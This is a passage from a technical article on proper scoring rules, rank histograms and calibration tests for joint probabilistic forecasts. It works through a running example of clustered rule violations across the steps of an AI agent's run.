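The score is proper because each bracket holds the error of a forecast mean, and the expected squared error is smallest at the true mean. But it is not strictly proper, since adding the same amount to every step leaves it unchanged. To prove this, take any forecast and add a constant c to every step of every rollout. The difference between steps i and j becomes

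(Xᵢ + c) − (Xⱼ + c) = Xᵢ − Xⱼ

so every expectation in the formula stays the same, and so does the score, whatever the outcome. The amount c may even vary from one rollout to the next, because it cancels within each rollout.

In the ten-step example, all steps of an episode have the same outcome. The clustered forecast predicts no differences between steps, so it scores 0 every time. Under the independent forecast, two steps differ with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so with unit weights the 90 ordered pairs contribute 90 × 0.095² = 0.812. (With only ten rollouts, the plain estimate would average about 1.59.) But a forecast that every step breaks a rule also scores 0, and so does a forecast that no step does. These two forecasts differ by 1 at every step, and the clustered forecast is the second one with 1 added to every step in one rollout in twenty.

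An evaluator can detect the forecast of constant violations by adding the step-level Brier scores, on which it loses 9.5 and the clustered forecast loses 0.475. The sum is still not strictly proper, because it does not assess the joint distribution of three or more steps.

*A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) recommends diagnosing a model of the spacing between vehicles by fitting it twice, once by minimising each of the two scores. If the fits disagree, the model's assumptions about noise are probably wrong. If they agree, the correlations are adequate only in the respects that the two scores measure.

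### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

Another way to score rollouts is to reduce them to their means and covariances. Let μ be the list of forecast means and Σ the forecast covariance matrix, which has the variance of each step on its diagonal and the covariances between steps elsewhere. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is

DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The first term penalises a wide forecast. The second term measures how far the outcome lies from the mean, relative to the forecast's spread and correlations. Apart from constants, the score is the logarithmic score of a normal distribution with this mean and covariance. Estimating the covariances from m rollouts takes about mT² operations, and inverting the matrix takes about T³.

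Suppose the true distribution has mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀. The expected score is then

log det Σ + tr(Σ⁻¹Σ₀) + (μ₀ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. No other feature of either distribution appears in the formula, so every forecast with the right means and covariances ties with the truth. The score is proper but not strictly proper.

In the three-step example from the previous section, two fair coin flips decide steps one and two, and step three succeeds only when they match. The true forecast gives complete success a probability of 1/4. A forecast in which all steps are independent gives it 1/8, and one in which step three succeeds only when the first two differ gives it 0. All three forecasts have the same means and covariances, so the score based on them is −1.16 for each forecast in every episode. The variogram score cannot distinguish them either,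 since any two steps differ half the time under each. The energy score can, with expected values of 0.530, 0.561 and 0.653 respectively.

The clustered forecast has no Dawid–Sebastiani score because its ten steps are copies of one another, so its covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and no inverse. Estimating the covariance matrix from rollouts can cause the same failure for other forecasts. Ziel and Berk point out that an evaluator needs more rollouts than steps, and even that may not be enough for rare events. In 100 rollouts of the independent forecast, there is about a 6% chance that some step never has a violation, which makes that step's estimated variance zero.

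### Scoring the dependence separately

Ziel and Berk wanted a score that reacts more strongly to errors in the dependence structure, so they separated the dependence structure from the marginals. They replaced each value Xₜ with its position Uₜ = Fₜ(Xₜ) in its marginal distribution. For example, a command that runs longer than 90% of the forecast durations has position 0.9. If the variables are continuous, every position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The joint distribution of the positions is the copula. By Sklar's theorem, the marginals and the copula together determine the joint distribution of the original values.

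The marginal-copula score multiplies a score for each part:

MCS(F, y) = CS(C, u) × ∑ₜ aₜ CRPS(Fₜ, yₜ)

Here C is the forecast copula, u is the list of observed positions, and the aₜ are positive weights. CS can be the energy score of the positions, in which case the computation needed is about the same as for the energy score. Ziel and Berk multiply rather than add because the CRPS has units, such as minutes or dollars, and the copula score has none. If the two scores were added, switching from minutes to seconds would change their relative importance.

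They state that the score is strictly proper if both of its parts are strictly proper and the variables are continuous. Continuity matters because a discrete variable does not have uniform positions. A step with a 5% chance of violation has only two possible positions, 0.95 if it is clean and 1 if it is a violation. For two such steps, the joint forecast fixes the copula at only one point, where its value is the chance that both are clean. Infinitely many copulas share that value, so two people could issue the same joint forecast with different copulas and receive different scores. Most agent actions also have no order, so a choice between a search tool and an email tool has no position unless someone numbers the tools arbitrarily.

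Even for continuous variables, the claim is too strong if the evaluator multiplies the parts episode by episode. The marginal score then acts as a weight that depends on the outcome, like the division by episode length that made the log score improper. Products of Brier scores, where lower is better, have the same problem. Suppose two questions always have the same answer, which is yes 30% of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 30% to both has an expected product of 0.078, but one who says 30% to one and 70% to the other gets a better score of 0.044. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging each part over all episodes before multiplying.

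Another difficulty is that the observed positions depend on the true marginals, which nobody knows. Using the forecast's own marginals instead can reward a bad forecast. If they are too wide, too many outcomes get positions near 0.5, and Ziel and Berk found that the copula score can then be lower than the true distribution's. To fix this, they rank the positions at each step across all episodes, which forces them to be uniform. The evaluator then needs a batch of comparable runs, and each run's score depends on the rest of the batch.

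### Kernel scores in general

The energy score remains proper if we replace the straight-line distance by certain other measures of dissimilarity. For a symmetric function h(x, y), the kernel score is

S(F, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′)

It is proper if h is *conditionally negative definite*, meaning that for any trajectories x₁, …, xₙ and any weights a₁, …, aₙ that sum to zero,

∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ aᵢ aⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0

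The reason is short. Let P be a forecast and Q the truth, and let a(x) = P(x) − Q(x). These weights sum to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Writing out the expected scores shows that P loses to Q by

−½ ∑ₓ ∑ₓ′ a(x) a(x′) h(x, x′)

and the condition ensures that this is never negative. The score is strictly proper if the loss is zero only when P and Q are equal. Steinwart and Ziegel show that, for bounded kernels, this is what machine-learning researchers mean by a "characteristic" kernel, so results from either field apply in the other.

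Geometrically, a suitable h is the squared distance between points in some space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions, where each trajectory has a point. A forecast corresponds to the average of its rollouts' points, and its expected score is worse than the true distribution's by the squared distance between their two averages. Choosing h therefore means choosing which features of a trajectory to average. The variogram score belongs to this family, with the differences between steps as its features, so it also has the unbiased estimator. *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) observes that one can prove the variogram score proper without the negative-definiteness condition.

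The simplest h is 0 for identical trajectories and 1 for all others. The result is half the Brier score for whole trajectories, which is strictly proper but gives no credit for near misses. On long runs, almost no two rollouts match exactly, so a practical estimate would contain almost no information.

Strict propriety guarantees that a wrong forecast scores worse on average than the true distribution, but the difference may be too small to notice. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, no strictly proper kernel score with a bounded kernel can reliably separate distributions that give some event very different probabilities.

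### Scores for one feature of a run

Often an evaluator cares about one feature of the run, such as the number of violations. Pic and colleagues show that one may apply any function T to both the rollouts and the outcome and then use any proper score for the result:

S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y))

If y comes from the true distribution, then T(y) comes from the transformed true distribution, and under a proper score no other forecast of T(y) has a better expected score. Strict propriety carries over only if T never maps two different trajectories to the same value. A single summary number normally maps many trajectories to the same value, so errors that leave the distribution of that number unchanged don't affect the score. The amount of computation depends on T, but calculating the CRPS of a single number only requires sorting its values across the m rollouts.

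Weighted sums of proper scores are also proper. The variogram score applies both principles. It transforms a trajectory into the difference between two steps, takes the squared error, and adds up over pairs. Other transformations that Pic and colleagues use for weather have direct counterparts for agents. A total over a river basin becomes a total over an episode, a maximum temperature becomes the most severe action in a run, and a patch of neighbouring locations becomes a window of consecutive steps. An energy score for each window cannot detect dependence that extends beyond it. When scores on different scales are summed, those with the largest values dominate.

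The table gives expected scores when violations really cluster.

| | Clustered forecast | Independent forecast | Never a violation | Violation at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.150 | 0.195 | 0.158 | 3.004 |
| Variogram score | 0 | 0.812 | 0 | 0 |
| CRPS of the number of violations | 0.475 | 0.619 | 0.500 | 9.500 |
| Brier score for at least one violation | 0.048 | 0.171 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

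The Brier score for "at least one violation" is 3.6 times as high for the independent forecast as for the clustered one, while the energy score is only 1.3 times as high. A transformation that targets the right event can therefore make an error easier to see, but it also hides other errors. For example, a forecast of a single violation at a random step in one episode out of twenty has the same Brier score as the truth. Except for the variogram score, every score in the table is only about 5% higher for the forecast of zero risk than for the truth.

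Transformations can also focus a score on severe outcomes. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) develops weighted versions of the energy and variogram scores to do this. An evaluator might map every harmless trajectory to the same point, so that the score depends only on the harmful trajectories and the forecast probability of having one. Scoring all trajectories normally and then discarding the harmless ones would be a mistake, because forecasters could gain by exaggerating the risk of harm.

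Summaries also help when a forecast predicts the right event at slightly the wrong time. Suppose a forecaster predicts a violation at step four and it happens at step five. The straight-line distance between forecast and outcome is √2, but it would be only 1 if the forecaster had predicted no violation. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the forecast is penalized once for missing the violation at step five and once for predicting one at step four. Scoring the total number of violations over a window that contains both steps removes the penalty.

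### Path signatures

The signature kernel score uses the order of events as well as their number. It treats a trajectory as a path, a continuous line through the recorded values. The *signature* of a path is an infinite list of numbers that describe how its coordinates change and in what order. The first-order terms are the net changes in each coordinate. The second-order terms are

S^(i,j) = ∫∫ dx^i(r) dx^j(s), over all times r < s

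which combine an earlier change in coordinate i with a later change in coordinate j. Suppose coordinate 1 counts the confidential files an agent has read and coordinate 2 the emails it has sent. If the agent reads one file and then sends one email, S^(1,2) is 1 and S^(2,1) is 0. If it sends the email first, the values are reversed. Terms of order k do the same for k successive changes.

Dodson and Dutta (2025), in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*, explain that a signature identifies a path only up to its starting position and speed, so two additions are necessary. In the ten-step example, if each step is recorded as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a clean episode and one with a violation at every step are both constant paths and have identical signatures. Placing a zero before the first step distinguishes them, because the
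 path with violations then rises from 0 to 1. But the signature of a path with one coordinate depends only on its net change, so a single violation at step three, which takes the path up and back down, gives the same signature as a clean run. Adding time as a second coordinate prevents the path from retracing itself. The signature's second-order terms then include the area under the path, which is positive if a violation occurred, and its third-order terms depend on when it occurred.

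The signature kernel k(x, y) is the sum of the products of corresponding terms in two signatures, and the score is

S(F, y) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, y)

This is twice the kernel score with h = −k, and it has an unbiased estimator of the same kind. We can compute k without writing out the infinite list, because k also solves a partial differential equation. The work for each pair of paths generally grows with the square of their length. Dodson and Dutta report that with enough parallel processors the running time grows only in proportion to length, but the score still requires k for every pair of rollouts.

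In *Non-adversarial training of Neural SDEs with signature kernel scores*, Issa, Horvath and colleagues (2023) introduced the score for training models of random paths and proved that it is strictly proper on compact sets of paths in which one coordinate, normally time, only ever increases. Agent runs fit these conditions if they have a step limit and their recorded values are bounded. The steps needn't be numbers, because an evaluator can supply a separate kernel to compare individual steps, as long as that kernel is also characteristic. In practice, the signature's terms shrink quickly as their order rises, so errors that appear only in long chains of events may have little effect on the score. Dodson and Dutta apply the score to weather forecasts.

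### Distances between sequences of actions

An agent's record is usually a sequence of discrete actions, and runs vary in length. An obvious distance between two runs is the number of steps at which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. Amin, Marks and Weinstein (2025), in *Biological Sequence Kernels with Guaranteed Flexibility*, extend it to unequal lengths by padding the end of the shorter sequence with stop symbols. Their sequences are DNA, RNA and proteins, but the mathematics applies equally to actions.

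Using this distance directly in the energy score would be a mistake, because the distance is a sum over steps and the score would become a sum of marginal scores. In the ten-step example, it gives both the clustered and the independent forecast 0.475. Some of the non-Euclidean energy scores that Waghmare and Ziegel list as strictly proper also reduce to sums of marginal scores, because their outer exponent cancels the root inside the distance.

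Taking the square root of the number of mismatches solves the problem. If each action is written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that action's place, the straight-line distance between two runs is √2 times the square root of the number of mismatches. The result is therefore an ordinary energy score, which is strictly proper for runs with a step limit. Another solution is the kernel e^(−λd), where d is the number of mismatches and λ is a positive constant. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) divides this kernel by the lengths of both sequences, which reduces the influence of long runs. The score stays proper because the division applies to the rollouts as well as to the outcome.

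Counting mismatches still has a serious weakness for agents. If an agent lists its files one extra time at the start and then acts exactly as predicted, every later action is one place out of line, and nearly all of them may count as mismatches. Edit distance handles this better. *Efficient Global String Kernel with Random Features* (2019) defines it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, so one extra action adds only 1 to the distance.

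The edit distance is not conditionally negative definite, so using it in the energy score can reward a false forecast. *On Recursive Edit Distance Kernels with Application to Time Series Classification* (2010) gives a counterexample with five sequences of three letters, which could stand for actions. Suppose the true runs are dab, adc and bcd, with equal probability. Each is 3 edits from the others, so the true forecast has an expected score of ½ × ⅔ × 3 = 1. A false forecast gives probability ½ each to abc and bad, which never occur. Their average distance to the true runs is 1.667, and they are 3 edits apart, so this forecast has an expected score of 1.667 − 0.75 = 0.917. Lower scores are better, so the false forecast beats the true one.

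The problem extends beyond those five sequences. The edit distance meets the condition only if the alphabet has a single letter, which for an agent would mean a single possible action. Dynamic time warping, which stretches two sequences to align them, also fails the condition. Researchers still use edit distances in kernel methods, so an evaluator should check which distance any published "energy score" for action sequences uses.

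One can still use the edit distance safely as a transformation, by fixing a few reference runs in advance, replacing each rollout and the outcome with their edit distances to these references, and scoring the resulting numbers. The score is proper for any distance, but it can't detect errors that leave the distances to the references unchanged. With abc as the only reference in the example above, the CRPS is 0.222 for the true forecast and 0.75 for the false one.

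Counting short sequences of actions also tolerates small shifts. Biologists call these short sequences k-mers and compare sequences by how often each k-mer occurs. Amin and colleagues show that the standard kernel of this type is not characteristic. Its score depends only on the expected counts, so it can't distinguish forecasts whose expected counts are the same. Counting only single steps would miss the difference between the independent and clustered forecasts, because the expected number of violations is 0.5 under both. Counting pairs of successive steps would detect the difference, because the expected number of pairs of consecutive violations is 0.02 under the independent forecast and 0.45 under the clustered one.

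Amin and colleagues modify such kernels so that they can separate any two distributions over sequences of unequal length. Some of the modified kernels are as fast as the originals, but their alignment kernel, which allows for insertions and deletions, takes time proportional to the cube of the sequence length. Comparing all pairs of 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps with it would take roughly 500 billion basic operations per episode, against 50 million for counting mismatches. Comparing each rollout with only a few others would reduce this considerably.

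An evaluator could also use a neural network to turn each run into a list of numbers, so that runs with similar meaning lie close together, and apply the energy score to those lists. This score is proper by the transformation rule, and strictly proper if no two runs receive the same numbers. Even then, it may be a poor guide to improving a forecaster. Amin and colleagues construct an example in which the true sequence is a single letter A, and a longer string of n A's lies at distance 1/n from it. No two sequences receive the same numbers, but among strings of two or more A's, longer ones score better. Tuning a simulator against such a score could lead it to repeat an action more and more times when the real agent acts once and stops.

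## Calibration checks for joint forecasts

Even the forecaster with the best score may give probabilities that don't match what the agent does, so an evaluator also needs calibration checks. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), a forecast is calibrated if nobody can tell the observation from a random draw from the forecast. Standard methods test this for a single quantity, so an evaluator checking a trajectory forecast must first choose which feature of the run to check.

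### Ranks for a single quantity

Suppose a forecaster gives a distribution for how many minutes an episode will last. The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, is F(y), the forecast probability of a value no greater than the observed value y. If the forecaster gave a 30% chance of finishing within 12 minutes and the episode lasts exactly 12, the PIT is 0.3. When the forecasts are right, outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution equally often, so a histogram of the PITs from many episodes is flat.

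If the forecaster supplies only rollouts, the evaluator can pool the observed value with them and record its rank. With 19 rollouts there are 20 possible ranks. If the forecast is correct, the observation and the rollouts come from the same distribution, so each rank has a 5% chance and the histogram of ranks is flat too.

*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) describes how the shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong. A U shape means the observation often lies below or above all the rollouts, so the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope indicates bias, with forecast durations too long if most ranks are low and too short if most are high. Small samples can produce these shapes by chance. With 200 episodes and 20 possible ranks, each bar should contain ten episodes, give or take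 about three, so an evaluator may want fewer, wider bars.

For yes-or-no outcomes, F(y) can take only two values, so evaluators usually randomise the PIT. If the forecast chance of a violation is 5%, the evaluator draws the PIT uniformly between 0 and 0.95 for a clean step and between 0.95 and 1 for a violation. A correct forecast then gives a flat histogram again. For ranks, the equivalent is to break ties at random.

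### Flat histograms from bad forecasts

Forecasts can be wrong even when their PIT histogram is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. Each day's outcome is normal with variance 1 and a mean that changes from day to day. A master forecaster assigns each forecast to one of three students, chosen at random. One student always sets the mean half a unit too high, another sets it half a unit too low, and the third gets the mean right but gives a variance of 1.69. Every forecast is wrong, yet the cumulative frequencies of the PITs differ from those of a flat histogram by at most 0.0032. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, would need roughly 180,000 forecasts for a deviation that small to reach the 5% significance threshold.

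The errors cancel. The first two students' histograms slope in opposite directions and together make a U, and the third student's hump fills it in. A separate histogram for each student would expose all three. A forecaster of agents could pass in the same way by overstating the risk on coding tasks and understating it on web tasks, so the evaluator should split the histogram by type of task. (Lin and colleagues check confidence separately at each checkpoint of a run for a similar reason.)

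Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that U-shaped histograms can come from forecasts that are biased one way in some conditions and the other way in others, rather than from forecasts that are too narrow. It also shows that if a forecast has the right variances but the wrong covariances, the histogram for each variable can be flat while the histogram for a combination of variables is not.

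### Ranking whole trajectories

Trajectories have no natural order from low to high, so the evaluator needs a *pre-rank*, a function that turns each trajectory into one number. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Draw M rollouts for the episode from the forecast.
2. Apply the pre-rank to the observed trajectory and to every rollout.
3. Find the rank of the observed number among the M + 1 numbers, breaking ties at random.
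4. Repeat for many episodes and plot the ranks.

If the forecast is right, the observed trajectory is one more draw from it, and the histogram is flat for any pre-rank. Allen and colleagues stress that evaluators have great freedom in choosing the pre-rank. The trajectory needn't consist of numbers, so the pre-rank can be anything a program can compute from an agent's transcript. The only restriction is that the pre-rank must treat the observation and the rollouts alike. For example, an evaluator who rescales the steps must base the scaling on past data, or on the observation and rollouts together.

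In the ten-step example, let the pre-rank be the number of violations, and suppose that violations cluster while the forecaster treats the steps as independent. All ten per-step histograms are flat. But the forecaster expects only 60% of episodes to have no violations, and 95% have none. Of 200 real episodes, about 190 fall in the lowest 60% of the forecast distribution. In a histogram with ten bars, a correct forecast would put about 20 episodes in each bar. Here the first six bars hold about 32 each, the next three are empty, and the last holds the ten episodes with violations.

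When violations are rare, many episodes add no information to this histogram. With the correct clustered forecast and 19 rollouts, the observation and all the rollouts have no violations in 36% of episodes, so the observation's rank is random. Allen and colleagues note that leaving such cases out does not change how to read the histogram.

### What each pre-rank can miss

The table compares five pre-ranks.

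| Pre-rank | What it measures | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank | How many trajectories are no higher at any step | Works on short trajectories | Nearly flat on long ones, even for bad forecasts |
| Average rank | The mean of the ranks at the separate steps | Shows the direction of a bias | Errors at different steps can cancel |
| Band depth | How central the trajectory is, averaged over steps | Shows whether forecasts are too wide or too narrow | Does not show the direction of a bias |
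| Variogram-type | How similar steps a fixed distance apart are | Isolates dependence at that distance | Insensitive to bias and to overall spread |
| Number of violations | The count over the episode | Shows clustering | Ignores which steps go wrong |

The multivariate rank fails on long trajectories because they cross. If steps are independent, the chance that one trajectory is no higher than another at all of 15 steps is 1 in 32,768. Almost all trajectories therefore tie, and breaking ties at random makes the histogram flat even when the forecast is miscalibrated. *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz) reports this result for 15 steps and forecasts whose standard deviation was half the true value. More rollouts don't seem to fix the problem.

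They proposed the average rank and band depth as replacements. The average rank is computed from single-step ranks, but it still depends on how the steps move together. If the real steps move together, a trajectory that is high at one step is high at all of them, and its average rank is extreme. In rollouts with independent steps, high and low ranks offset each other. With ten steps and many rollouts, the average rank of a fully dependent trajectory has ten times the variance of an independent one, so real episodes land too often at both ends and the histogram is U-shaped. If the forecast makes the steps too dependent, the histogram has a hump in the middle.

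A U-shaped average-rank histogram can therefore mean either that the forecasts are too narrow or that their steps are too weakly related. Checking each step's histogram first helps to distinguish these causes. The average rank also misses small errors in spread. Allen and colleagues found it insensitive when the forecast variance was 0.85 instead of 1. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found a clear U-shape for a much larger error, when the forecast standard deviation was half the true one.

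For band depth, a low rank means that the observed trajectory is an outlier, and a high rank means that it is unusually central. An excess of low ranks can come from forecasts that are too narrow or from a bias in either direction. This ambiguity matters when evaluating agents, because a run with surprisingly many violations and one with surprisingly few both get low ranks.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also tested forecasts with the right distribution at every step but the wrong pattern of correlation between steps. In one case, the real correlations oscillated around the forecast ones as the distance between steps grew. The average-rank histogram was flat, but band depth revealed the error. In another case, the real correlations persisted over much longer distances than forecast, and average rank showed the error most clearly. They conclude that no pre-rank is best and that evaluators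 should look at several.

Allen and colleagues prefer pre-ranks that each target one property: the mean over steps for location, the variance over steps for scale, and for dependence the variogram-type quantity

ρ(y) = −γ(h) / s²

where γ(h) is half the average squared difference between steps h apart and s² is the variance across the steps of that one trajectory. Dividing by s² makes the pre-rank less sensitive to errors of scale. In their simulations, each of the three distinguished forecasts that were too high from forecasts that were too low on its own property.

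The dependence pre-rank is undefined for the real episodes in the ten-step example. Each episode is either all clean or all violations, so γ(h) and s² are both zero and their ratio is undefined. The count of violations, which is ten times the location pre-rank, works better, even though it is meant to measure location. It can't distinguish two consecutive violations from two that are far apart, but the k-mer scores can because they count consecutive pairs.

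A model trained with a good score still needs these checks. In *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization*, Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb (2025) used the logarithmic score to train neural networks on 18 real datasets with 2 to 16 outcomes each. The forecasts were significantly miscalibrated for every pre-rank. If a model cannot represent the true distribution, the version with the lowest score may be sharp but miscalibrated.

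Checking several pre-ranks raises the chance of a false alarm, as does looking at the results after every episode. Allen and colleagues handle both problems with *e-values*. The evaluator starts with a value of 1 and after each episode multiplies it by

(M + 1) · p(r)

where r is the observed rank and p(r) is the evaluator's estimate, from earlier episodes only, of how often that rank occurs. If the true histogram is flat, the expected factor is 1, and the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator may therefore stop as soon as it does. With five pre-ranks, a simple correction raises the threshold to 100. The guarantee requires that earlier ranks carry no information about the next one under a correct forecast, which can fail if many agents are running at once and their results arrive late.

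### Using a score as the pre-rank

A score turns a forecast and a trajectory into one number. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, use such scores to test *auto-calibration*, which means that whenever the forecaster issues the distribution F, the outcomes follow F. Hamill's forecaster is not auto-calibrated, despite the nearly flat histogram. Testing auto-calibration directly would require estimating a whole distribution of trajectories for each forecast, so Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle test two of its consequences.

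The *generalised Box transform test* takes the PIT of the score. For each episode, the evaluator computes

U = P(S(F, X) ≤ S(F, y))

which is the share of rollouts X whose score is no higher than that of the observed trajectory y. Under auto-calibration, U is uniform. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecaster is overconfident, because the real scores are worse than the forecast implied.

The *entropy test* compares averages. It computes

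D = S(F, y) − E S(F, X)

the actual score minus the score the forecaster should expect if the forecast is right, and tests whether D averages zero. A positive average again indicates overconfidence.

In the ten-step example, each extra violation adds log 19, or 2.94 nats, to the log score of the independent forecast, so the average score depends only on the expected number of violations. The average would be 1.985 nats if the forecast were correct, and it is also exactly 1.985 nats when violations cluster. The entropy test with the log score therefore cannot detect the clustering, or any other error about dependence, when a forecast treats steps as independent and has the right marginals. The Box transform test does detect the clustering, because ranking trajectories by log score is the same as ranking them by number of violations.

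The entropy test also succeeds with the energy score. The independent forecaster's expected score is 0.378, but its actual score is 0.195. The forecaster is underconfident on average because most real episodes are cleaner than forecast.

The choice of score matters in less extreme cases too. Knüppel and colleagues simulated 200 forecasts of ten normal variables, with a forecast correlation of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.4. At the 5% level, the Box transform test detected the error 97% of the time with the log score and 58% with the energy score. The entropy test with the energy score detected it only 8% of the time, barely more often than it would reject a correct forecast.

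For the energy score, the evaluator should split the rollouts into two sets, as Knüppel and colleagues do, and measure the distance from each trajectory in one set to the rollouts in the other. Allen and colleagues scored each rollout against a set that included itself. This made the real trajectory score worse than the rollouts almost regardless of what was wrong with the forecast, so nearly all the histograms had the same shape.

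### The Rosenblatt transform

One-step-ahead forecasts allow a check that needs no pre-rank. Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, showed in 1952 how to turn a continuous multivariate distribution into independent uniform variables. In the notation of an episode, the transform at step t is

zₜ = F(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

or the PIT of the one-step-ahead forecast. If the joint forecast is right, every zₜ is uniform and they are all independent. The converse also holds for a single joint forecast that applies to every episode, because one can recover the trajectory from its z values. When forecasts differ between tasks, errors can cancel as they do for Hamill's forecaster.

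Independence needs its own test. In *Unconditional and Conditional Density Forecast Calibration*, a 2021 blog post, the econometrician Francis Diebold emphasises that checking uniformity alone is not enough. In the ten-step example, the independent forecaster's randomised z values are uniform at each step. But in every episode they are either all below 0.95 or all above it, which would almost never happen across many episodes if the values were independent.

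Randomisation makes dependence between steps harder to see. The violations at two steps have a correlation of 1, but the corresponding z values have a correlation of only 0.14, because most of their variation comes from random noise added by the evaluator. For yes-or-no steps, it is therefore better to test the violations directly for independence from the history, or at least to repeat the randomisation several times.

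Economists have used the transform for decades. Knüppel and colleagues list three difficulties with it: testing uniformity and independence together loses power when there are many variables, the result depends on the order of the variables, and the conditional distributions are hard to estimate from samples alone. Dovern and Manner (2020) add that researchers can report whichever order gives the result they prefer.

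Agent runs avoid part of this problem because their steps are already ordered in time, and a forecaster that predicts each next action gives the conditional probabilities directly. But the evaluator still has to choose an order for the possible actions at each step, and for the agents if several act at once. Fixing these orders before looking at the data keeps the evaluator from choosing them based on the results.

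### Intervals that contain the whole run

A central 90% interval should contain 90% of outcomes, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes counting how often it does as one way to check calibration. Suppose someone forecasts how long each of ten steps will take, and the 90% interval for each step has perfect coverage. The chance that the whole run stays inside its ten intervals still depends on how the steps are related. It is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the steps are independent, 90% if all ten leave their intervals together or not at all, and zero if exactly one step always falls outside.

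For a ten-step run, widening each step's interval from 90% to 99% guarantees at least 90% coverage of the whole run, however the steps depend on each other, because ten 1% chances of a miss give at most a 10% chance of any miss. For normal forecasts, this makes the intervals 57% wider, which is more than necessary if the steps move together.

A joint prediction region accounts for the forecast's dependence between steps. For each rollout, the evaluator finds the largest deviation from the forecast mean at any step, measured in that step's standard deviations. The 90th percentile of these largest deviations is the number of standard deviations the band extends on either side of the mean at every step. If the joint forecast is right, the band contains 90% of real runs in full. Checking this coverage is a pre-rank test with the largest deviation as the pre-rank, but it uses only one point of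 the histogram.

A prediction set can have good coverage and still miss the runs that matter. In the ten-step example, the smallest set of trajectories to which the independent forecast assigns at least 90% probability contains the clean run and the ten runs with a single violation, for a total of 91.4%. When violations actually cluster, this set contains 95% of runs, slightly more than forecast. But it misses every run with a violation, because those runs have ten violations and the set only includes runs with at most one.

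*Conformal prediction* sets the band's width from past episodes rather than from rollouts, so its coverage doesn't depend on the forecast being right. Suppose an evaluator has 99 past runs that the forecaster didn't train on, and computes the largest standardised deviation in each. A band as wide as the 90th smallest of these deviations will contain the next run with a probability of at least 90%. As with the rank histogram, the argument is that if the new run is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its deviation is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. A poor forecast makes the band wide but doesn't reduce its coverage below 90%.

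The exchangeable unit is the whole run, because steps within a run depend on one another. Exchangeability fails when a developer updates the agent, when the tasks get harder, or when the 99 past runs come from a few tasks and the new run comes from a different one. The coverage guarantee is also an average over runs, so a band that contains every easy run and 80% of the hard ones has 90% coverage if the two kinds are equally common. Covering rare failures requires a lot of data, because a finite band with a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 past runs.

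### Calibration relative to a set of tests

As the ten-step example shows, whether a forecast is "calibrated" depends on the tests one has in mind.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues made this precise for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021). They use a set of tests, each of which takes an outcome that is either real or sampled with the predicted probability, and accepts or rejects it as real. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for that set if no test accepts real outcomes noticeably more or less often than sampled ones.

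The same definition applies to a joint forecast, with trajectories in place of single outcomes and rollouts as the samples. A test that uses only one step accepts real runs and the independent forecaster's rollouts equally often. If the test instead accepts only runs with either zero or ten violations, it accepts every real run but only 60% of the rollouts, a difference of 40 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues also distinguish tests by how much access they have to the predictor. The weakest tests receive only the case and its outcome. Stronger tests also receive the prediction for that case, and even stronger ones can query the predictor on other cases or read its code. They therefore argue that auditors of risk-prediction systems should be able to query the system, not just see its past predictions. For agents, such access would let an evaluator request the probability of a violation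 at step two given a violation at step one. The independent forecaster would give 5%, and a few bad episodes would be enough to refute that figure.

The ten-step example has 1,024 trajectories and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ episode events, each of which defines a test, so no evaluator can run them all. Only the true distribution passes every test, but a forecast is good enough for a decision if it passes the tests for the events that decision depends on.

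## Simulation studies where the true distribution is known

With real data, the true distribution is unknown, so nobody can tell when a score ranks the wrong forecaster higher. In a simulation, the researcher picks the distribution, draws outcomes from it, and scores both the true forecast and a copy with one planted error, such as a missing correlation. If the copy scores as well as the true forecast, the score has failed to detect the error. The researcher repeats the experiment many times to estimate the score's *power*, the probability that it detects the error with a given amount of data.

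A strictly proper score may still have little power to distinguish between forecasts. Stock argues in a dissertation that a score should also give clearly different values to clearly different forecasts. Researchers have run several simulation studies on joint forecasts to test which scores do this, and they disagree about the energy score.

### How much the energy score changes

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, simulated two normal variables with equal variances. They drew 1,000 outcomes and compared the true forecast with one with the wrong mean, variance or correlation, using 1,000 samples from each forecast. They measured the relative change, which is the percentage by which the error raises the average energy score.

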